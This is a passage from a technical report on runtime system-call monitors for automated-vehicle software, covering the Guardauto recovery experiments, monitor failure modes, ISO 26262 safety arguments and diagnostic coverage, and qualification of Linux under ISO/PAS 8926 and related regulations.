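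#### Tests and recovery times

Cheng and colleagues tested recovery with recorded driving data. Each test lasted 200 seconds, and the fault occurred at second 80. In the first test, an attack used up the localization partition's memory and delayed its position messages. In the second, a software failure crashed the fusion component. *Guardauto* detected both faults and restored the messages from a backup.

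Starting a cold backup, one that was not already running, took an average of 4.64 seconds from the start of recovery to the first new message. A vehicle at 30 metres per second would travel 139 metres in that time, or about 169 metres with a one-second observation window included. Booting a container took 0.47 seconds and starting a localization program took 0.64. Most of the remaining 3.53 seconds came from a conflict in the container manager, which was trying to start one partition and stop another at the same time. Sending the stop request slightly later cut this part from seconds to hundreds of milliseconds.

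Like *Guardauto*, *A Multilayered Security Infrastructure for Connected Vehicles* (2023) reports slow container recovery. Its container system took up to 1.71 seconds to react to an intrusion, during which a vehicle at the same speed would travel 51 metres.

The tests of cooperation between monitors were simulations, which assumed that a hot backup, already running, could take over in 650 milliseconds. The monitors correctly identified the original failure in all five scenarios. After a single failure in fusion, the affected components all recovered in about 1.5 seconds. With failures in four components, recovery took 2.7 seconds. These times start after the first detection, so they exclude the observation window.

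*Guardauto* slightly lengthened the mean delay of localization messages and made those delays more irregular. The mean delays of two larger kinds of image message changed by less than 5%.

These results support the recovery design better than the call monitor. The memory reports could have revealed the first fault, and the missing heartbeat could have revealed the second, without any analysis of calls. Cheng and colleagues did not test the call classifier separately in *Guardauto* or measure how often the complete system raised false alarms. The recorded data also kept playing whatever the software did, so no car had to steer during the 4.64 seconds.

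### Faults in the monitor

A crashed monitor raises no alarms, but neither does a working monitor on a healthy vehicle, so something else has to check that the monitor works. A heartbeat alone is no more reliable for this than it is for a safety application. Developers can instead have a small program make a harmless but forbidden system call every few seconds, while a watchdog outside the main processor checks for the resulting alarm. If the alarm doesn't arrive, some part of the chain from capture to reporting has failed. The watchdog can be simple enough for engineers to examine completely, so they don't have to keep adding monitors to check other monitors.

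Separate monitors help only if they can fail independently. *Guardauto* gave each component its own monitor so that one failure would not disable the others, but all the monitors ran in Xen's management partition. If that partition hung, the vehicle would lose every monitor and its means of recovery at once.

A working monitor can also take processor time from the driving software. At low priority it falls behind when the computer is busy, which is often when something is going wrong, but at high priority it may delay steering. An average limit, such as 2% of a core, still allows long bursts, so developers should also cap the monitor's time in each control cycle, for example at 0.2 milliseconds of each 10-millisecond cycle. Giving the monitor its own core reduces the problem further, although the capture hooks still run on the driving software's cores.

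Some capture methods let a faulty monitor stop the driving software. Under process tracing, for example, a program hangs at its next system call if the tracer hangs. Breakpoints that wait for a monitor's answer carry the same risk. The system needs a short time limit on the wait, after which the program continues unmonitored. An attacker could try to exploit that limit by overloading the monitor, so the vehicle should treat the loss of monitoring as a fault in its own right.

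How strongly the vehicle should react when the monitor fails is less obvious, because the driving software may still be working correctly. An emergency stop would do as much harm as one caused by any other false alarm. Driving on indefinitely is also wrong. Stolte and colleagues note that automotive engineers regularly plan for one fault at a time, and a monitor that failed unnoticed last week already counts as that fault. For many vehicles, a reasonable compromise would be to finish the journey at reduced speed, or end it at the next safe stopping place, and not start another until the monitor works again.

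## What a monitor can contribute under road-vehicle safety standards

A carmaker that relies on a monitor has to explain in its safety case what the monitor contributes. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk. In *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design*, Loba, Graubohm and colleagues (2026) warn that collecting the documents that standards require does not produce a sound argument. They also repeat a concern from earlier research that teams who gather evidence first tend to build the argument around whatever they have. A team whose monitor detected every attack in a test could easily build its argument around that result.

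### From a safety goal to a requirement

Under ISO 26262, engineers write a safety goal for each hazardous event and give the goal that event's ASIL. Conejo and colleagues rate the control failure in their Renault Mégane example ASIL B in one driving scenario, C in another and D on a busy one-lane road. One safety goal covers all three scenarios, so it has to meet the highest rating, ASIL D.

Engineers then refine the goal until it is specific enough to program and test. For a planner that publishes ten trajectories a second, the result might look like this:

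1. Safety goal: the vehicle must not follow an outdated trajectory into danger.
2. Functional safety requirement: the vehicle must notice when new trajectories stop, and switch to a fallback.
3. Technical safety requirement: a monitor must report any gap of more than 150 milliseconds, and the fallback must take control within three seconds of the last trajectory.
4. Software safety requirement: the monitor must restart a timer at each successful `write` to the trajectory socket and raise an alarm when the timer reaches 150 milliseconds.

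A requirement to "report abnormal calls" would not fit into this chain because it does not specify which hazard it addresses, how soon the monitor must report or which test the monitor must pass.

The monitor also inherits the ASIL of the requirement it implements. AUTOSAR's overview of functional safety measures (2023) treats its own safety mechanisms as safety-related software that must be developed to a matching level. If a carmaker relies on a monitor to meet an ASIL D requirement, the monitor must be developed to ASIL D, and none of the system-call monitors in the published experiments has been.

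Requirements about driving behaviour are usually closer to the safety goal than requirements about system calls. *Safety Analysis of Automated Driving Platforms Using Digital Twin Simulation*, by Awaad, Elged and colleagues, turns requirements from ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 into rules on following distance, speed and collisions, and checks them while Apollo drives in the CARLA simulator.

An error in their published code also shows why a monitor needs careful verification. The usual formula for a safe following distance assumes that the car may accelerate as hard as it can before it responds, but one line of the code uses the maximum braking rate instead of the maximum acceleration. At 20 metres per second, this adds only about 0.3 metres to the required distance, which is harmless. A similar error that reduced the required distance would make the monitor accept gaps that are too short.

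### Error detection and freedom from interference

Under Part 6 of ISO 26262, which covers software development, developers are expected to choose error-detection mechanisms based on their safety analysis. Examples in the standard include range checks, plausibility checks and monitoring of program execution by an external element. A rule-based system-call monitor fits the last example fairly well if it runs outside both the program and the kernel the program depends on. The developer still has to show which faults the monitor detects and how quickly.

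When software with different ASILs shares a computer, Part 6 also requires developers to either develop all of it to the highest of those ASILs or ensure freedom from interference. An annex groups the faults that can cause interference, and a call monitor helps with some groups more than others.

| Type of interference | Examples | What a call monitor might detect | Usual main protection |
|---|---|---|---|
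| Memory | Corrupted contents, access to another program's memory, stack overflow | A later crash or an unusual sequence of calls | Memory protection enforced by the processor |
| Timing and execution | Blocked execution, deadlock, wrong allocation of processor time | Late or missing calls | Time budgets and watchdogs |
| Exchange of information | Lost, repeated, delayed or corrupted messages | Failed or late calls | Counters, time stamps and checksums |

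Call monitoring is most promising for timing faults, but a late call does not identify the program that caused the delay. AUTOSAR notes that an unrelated task can make another task miss its deadline, so its operating system for small controllers limits how long each task may run, how long it may block a shared resource and how often it may start. These limits stop the program that is taking too much time, whereas a call monitor on the planner would only report that the planner is late.

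AUTOSAR's deadline supervision checks the time only when the program reaches the second checkpoint, so it never reports a program that gets stuck before then. Developers need alive supervision or an invariant with its own timer to cover that case.

AUTOSAR's Classic platform, which runs on small controllers, has established mechanisms for this kind of separation. *Freedom from Interference Challenges for Adaptive Autosar Based Platform* (2025) describes significant difficulties in achieving the same separation on the Adaptive platform, which is for high-performance computers. A carmaker would most likely want a call monitor on those computers.

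### Dependent failures and a monitor inside the kernel

ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 9* (2018) sets the requirements for analysing dependent failures. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 1* (2018) distinguishes two kinds. In a cascading failure, one element fails and causes another to fail. In a common cause failure, a single event or root cause directly makes several elements fail.

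A monitor inside the kernel is exposed to both cascading and common-cause failures when it checks that kernel. A kernel bug could overwrite the monitor's list of permitted calls, which would be a cascading failure. Or the kernel's clock could run at half speed, so the monitor would measure a 200-millisecond gap between trajectories as 100 milliseconds and accept it. ISO gives a similar example of a system that compares readings from two temperature sensors. If the same fault shifts both readings, the difference stays small and the system does not detect the fault.

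Memory protection doesn't separate the monitor from a faulty driver in the same Linux kernel, because all code in the kernel runs with full privileges. Under the rule for mixed ASILs, the developer would have to bring all of that kernel code up to the monitor's ASIL. In an unqualified kernel, the monitor can still produce useful diagnostic records, but it is weak evidence that the kernel works. A certified kernel improves the case for using an internal monitor to check applications, but the kernel's remaining bugs could still affect the monitor.

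Independence also matters for ASIL decomposition, in which engineers divide a safety requirement into redundant requirements with lower ASILs. An ASIL D requirement can become two ASIL B requirements, one C and one A, or one D and one QM. *ASIL-Decomposition and Related DFA for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019) explains that both requirements keep the original ASIL if the elements that implement them are not sufficiently independent. Decomposition does not relax the requirements for random hardware failures, and reviews and audits stay at the level of the safety goal.

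A planner and a call monitor on the same Linux system, each rated ASIL B, cannot be counted together as ASIL D. One reason is that they share a kernel. The other is that each element in a decomposition has to be able to satisfy the original requirement by itself, and a call monitor cannot prevent a collision if the planner publishes a wrong trajectory on time.

A more defensible design would assign QM to the planner and ASIL D to a separate trajectory checker and fallback. The system-call monitor would then have no formal role in meeting the safety goal, though it might still reduce how often the vehicle needs the fallback.

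### Why a learned detector earns little credit

A learned detector adds difficulties that a rule-based monitor avoids. Its training recordings define what counts as normal, so engineers have no separate specification to check its decisions against. They can measure how often it raised an alarm in a test, but they cannot easily show that it will raise one for every fault in a specified group. Retraining produces a different detector, and the old test results do not automatically apply to it.

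A detector also cannot satisfy a requirement for a safe reaction if false alarms are so frequent that the carmaker can only log the alarms.

The simplest solution is to claim no safety credit for the detector. Engineers would develop it as QM software and show that it cannot disturb the driving software by using too much processor time, blocking system calls or triggering unnecessary reactions. This is much less work than proving that it detects dangerous faults.

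An uncredited monitor can still test assumptions in the safety case. *Coordinating Stakeholders in the Consideration of Performance Indicators and Respective Interface Requirements* (Schubert, Loba et al., 2026) describes earlier proposals to attach measurable indicators to individual claims. Suppose a safety case assumes that the planner stalls less than once in 10,000 hours. If monitors across a fleet record ten stalls in 10,000 hours, the assumption is probably wrong.

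Some claims have no such indicator. Schubert and colleagues give the example of the probability of missing a pedestrian, which a moving vehicle cannot measure directly because it has no way to identify the pedestrians it missed. They suggest indirect measures such as the perception model's uncertainty, the weather and the time of day. System calls would be a much poorer indirect measure of this probability.

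### Diagnostic coverage and detection rate

Diagnostic coverage may look like the same thing as a detection rate. Semiconductor Engineering's *ISO 26262* gives the standard's definition as the proportion of a hardware element's failure rate that safety mechanisms detect or control. If the element can fail in several ways, the ratio is

DC = Σ c<sub>i</sub>λ<sub>i</sub> / Σ λ<sub>i</sub>

Here λ<sub>i</sub> is the rate of failure mode i, and c<sub>i</sub> is the share of those failures that the mechanisms detect or control. Part 5 of ISO 26262 uses 60%, 90% and 99% as reference values for low, medium and high coverage.

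Weighting by failure rate can change the result greatly. Suppose faults in a processor crash the planner 10 times per billion hours, hang it 10 times and make it publish wrong values 80 times. A call monitor detects every crash and hang but none of the wrong values. Its diagnostic coverage for these faults is (10 + 10) / 100, or 20%. If engineers tested it on 50 crashes and 50 hangs, they would measure a detection rate of 100%.

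*Multi-IF*'s perfect detection rate against a single malicious program has this weakness. Attacks also have no natural failure rate to use for the weights, because an attacker chooses when to act and can change the attack after learning how the monitor works.

Software bugs cause a similar problem. A bug produces its error whenever the right conditions occur, so ISO 26262 treats it as a systematic fault, which has no assigned failure rate and is to be reduced by careful development. Awaad and colleagues changed selected lines in Apollo's planner, for example to double the speed limit it read from the map, and their monitor reported 227 violations in 120 simulated seconds. The result confirms that the speed rule works, but a carmaker can't use it to determine what share of planner bugs the monitor would catch.

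Engineers could estimate a system-call monitor's coverage of random hardware faults by injecting faults in proportion to how often each part of the hardware fails. Gan and colleagues injected random bit flips into processor registers, which is closer to this method than testing with one malicious program, but they did not record system calls. An alarm should count toward coverage only if it leaves enough time for a safe reaction. False alarms must be measured separately because coverage does not include them.

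### A safety argument for an outdated trajectory

A short safety argument can start from the planner requirement above, applied to a driverless vehicle travelling on a motorway at 30 metres per second. If the planner hangs and nothing else reacts, the vehicle keeps following its last trajectory. Engineers rate the severity of a resulting collision S3, the exposure E4 and the controllability C3, which gives ASIL D.

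The main claim is that a planner that stops publishing will not cause a collision. It depends on several smaller claims.

| Claim | Evidence needed | What the call monitor contributes |
|---|---|---|
| The vehicle can safely follow its last trajectory for three seconds | Hazard analysis, simulation and vehicle tests | Nothing |
| An alarm comes within 150 milliseconds of the last trajectory | Timing analysis and injected hangs under full processor load | Direct support |
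| The monitor still works if the planner or kernel fails | Analysis of dependent failures and tests of an external watchdog | Nothing, since it cannot vouch for itself |
| The fallback takes control in the remaining 2.85 seconds | Measurements of the complete switch | The signal that starts the switch |
| False alarms do not create an unreasonable risk | Many hours of normal driving and tests of the fallback | A record of its alarms |

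The monitor is most useful for the second claim, which is fairly easy to test. The fourth claim rules out some recovery methods. *Guardauto*'s cold backup took an average of 4.64 seconds to produce its first new message, which would be too late for the vehicle. A hot backup that took over in 650 milliseconds, as Cheng and colleagues assumed in their simulations, would be ready about 0.8 seconds after the last trajectory.

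The first claim may be the hardest to defend, because a trajectory that was safe when the planner published it may become unsafe if another car brakes one second later. An independent emergency braking function could cover this case, but it would need its own sensors, requirements and evidence.

The monitor also needs a very low false-alarm rate. A planner that publishes ten times a second produces 36,000 gaps an hour. If one gap in a million exceeds 150 milliseconds for a harmless reason, the vehicle will switch to the fallback unnecessarily about every 28 hours. Engineers could allow longer gaps, since the fallback leaves some time to spare, but they would have to repeat the timing analysis.

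Even if every claim in the table holds, the planner could still publish a dangerous trajectory on time. Another part of the safety case has to address that hazard, with evidence from planner verification, driving tests and independent checks of each trajectory.

A simpler mechanism could also replace the call monitor in this argument, because the steering controller can itself check the age of the trajectories it receives. This check would detect both a stalled planner and messages lost on the way, and it would keep working if Linux crashed, provided the controller had its own computer and clock. For this hazard, the call monitor's main advantage is that it can help engineers find out why the trajectories stopped.

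### Qualification of existing software

Most driving computers contain software that was not developed under ISO 26262. Part 8 of the standard includes a procedure for qualifying such components, but it suits a small library with a clear specification better than an operating system. Jeffrey Osier-Mixon of Red Hat wrote that the standard lacked support for complex existing systems such as Linux.

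To address this gap, ISO published an additional specification in January 2024, ISO/PAS 8926, *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Use of pre-existing software architectural elements*. Red Hat took part in the work and had a commercial interest in the result. The specification classifies software by uncertainty about its provenance (how it was developed) and its complexity (how hard it is to understand and verify).

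| Complexity | P1: development followed a suitable standard | P2: gaps in the process are acceptable | P3: all other cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1: no sign of high complexity | Class I | Class I | Class II |
| C2: high but acceptable complexity | Class II | Class II | Class II |
| C3: all other cases | Class II | Class II | Not recommended |

Developers can qualify Class I software with the procedure in Part 8. Class II requires additional safety activities, which may include working out the architecture after the software has been written. The combinations P2 with C1 and P1 with C2 can be given a different class, depending on the evidence.

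Linux is highly complex by almost any measure, and its community does not follow a functional safety standard. A supporter might rate it P2 and C2, which gives Class II, while a sceptic might rate it P3 and C3, a combination ISO does not recommend for use in functional safety. The specification leaves these judgements to the developer, who must document the reasons.

The document also provides for external safety mechanisms that detect and control failures of the existing software. A monitor or kernel supervisor could serve as one. The assessment applies to a specific version and configuration, so engineers must check whether the evidence still holds after a kernel update.

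### Three ways to justify Linux

Engineers can analyse and test Linux with shared methods, buy a certified version or supervise an uncertified one from outside.

ELISA (Enabling Linux in Safety Applications) is an open-source project that develops methods for the first approach. Its supporters argue that the kernel is too large for each company to analyse alone, and that public methods let others find mistakes. Osier-Mixon describes it as the main open-source community for functional safety and says Red Hat's own approach is based partly on open work within it.

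The Linux kernel documentation explains how to use the system-call tracer `strace` and other tools to find the parts of the kernel that a program depends on. Engineers can then focus their analysis on those parts, although a trace shows only the paths that the program took during the test. ELISA offers methods and examples but not a certified kernel, so a carmaker still has to build the safety case for its own system.

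In May 2025, Red Hat announced an ASIL B certificate for its In-Vehicle Operating System, a version of Red Hat Enterprise Linux for cars. To obtain it, Red Hat relied on evidence of freedom from interference across the system's layers and on a new method for assessing existing open-source software. exida, which certified the operating system, had previously certified the Linux mathematics library to the same level. Murrali (2025), in *Red Hat Achieves Milestone With ASIL-B Certified In-Vehicle Operating System*, reported that the full release would follow in the third quarter of that year.

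The certificate is the strongest public result for Linux itself, but its scope is narrow. According to IT Brief UK, the first certification was to cover a Renesas device, with a Qualcomm device to follow. The announcements omit the test results, so outsiders cannot judge how thoroughly Red Hat tested the separation between programs. On 13 October 2026, Red Hat (2026) announced a collaboration with Ferrous Systems on safety-qualified tools for Rust, a programming language that prevents many memory errors.

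Red Hat's larger aim is a system that stays certified when carmakers update it in the field. This would answer Elektrobit's objection that each kernel update requires repeating much of the work. The test is how quickly Red Hat delivers certified updates compared with how quickly the Linux community publishes security fixes.

Elektrobit's external supervision leaves the kernel uncertified, so the safety argument should remain valid after most kernel updates. But each safety application must check its own data, and it stops if Linux crashes. The complete product has a positive technical assessment, which is weaker evidence than Red Hat's certificate.

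For an ASIL B function that needs many Linux services, Red Hat's route currently has better evidence. Supervision is more attractive if the carmaker wants to update the kernel often and the function can tolerate a stop. The two can also be combined, with a supervisor guarding against bugs missed during certification.

Neither product supports an ASIL D claim on its own. Running two ASIL B programs on the same Linux kernel does not achieve ASIL D by decomposition, because one kernel failure could stop both. An ASIL D steering function would need an independent computer or another element that does not depend on Linux.

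### Other standards and their status in late 2026

ISO 26262 covers malfunctions. Other documents cover attacks, weak performance, AI components and the complete safety case.

| Document | Question it addresses | Possible use of a call monitor |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448 | Is the vehicle safe when every part works as designed but its performance is inadequate? | Very limited |
| ISO/SAE 21434 | Has the manufacturer analysed and reduced the risk of attacks? | A measure for detecting intrusions |
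| UN Regulation 155 | Can the manufacturer manage cyberattacks well enough to obtain vehicle approval? | Detection and records for investigators |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Is an AI component safe enough for its task in a vehicle? | Little evidence about the component, but relevant to a learned detector |
| UL 4600 | Does the whole safety case for an autonomous vehicle hold together? | Evidence for individual claims |

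The published experiments on call monitoring fit the two cybersecurity documents best, since most of the experiments used malicious programs. UN Regulation 155 requires manufacturers to detect and respond to attacks, and a monitor with frequent false alarms can still help if analysts review its records. A carmaker cannot simply reuse evidence from these experiments in an ISO 26262 argument, because detecting an intruder does not show that the vehicle will react safely to a hardware fault.

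UL 4600 is the broadest entry in the table. Researchers cited by Loba and colleagues read ISO 26262 as allowing developers to treat the safety case as something to finish just before deployment, whereas UL 4600 makes it the basis of product development. ISO/PAS 8800 likewise describes the safety argument for an AI system as work that continues throughout the system's life. A monitor's developers therefore need to decide which claim it will support before they choose its rules or collect its training data.

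The 2018 edition of ISO 26262 still applies. ISO reviewed *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 6* (2018) in 2024 and left it in force. Work on the third edition is well advanced, and the draft of ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 8* (2026) entered a ballot on 14 October 2026 that should end in early January 2027. UL Solutions' *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024) predicted publication in 2027 and listed artificial intelligence among the subjects needing updates. Until the third edition is published, ISO/PAS 8926 remains a separate specification for existing software.

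The UN rules have changed faster. UNECE's vehicle forum adopted a regulation for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The amendments listed by GlobalAutoRegs (2026) show that it is UN Regulation 185. The regulation requires manufacturers to present a safety case and operate a safety management system, meaning company-wide processes for finding and controlling risks.

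The date the regulation takes effect is less clear. Autonomous Vehicle International reported that it would enter into force in about a month. However, the United Nations (2026) notice describes a procedure under which countries can object to the regulation or decline to apply it. They normally have six months to object, which points to early 2027.

In a session report published by GlobalAutoRegs, Japan's representative explained that the draft relied more heavily on the safety management system, the safety case, and in-service monitoring and reporting. A system-call monitor could supply some of the in-service data, such as the number of planner stalls per 10,000 hours. The manufacturer would have to decide in advance how many stalls would invalidate a claim in its safety case, and what it would do with the fleet if that happened.
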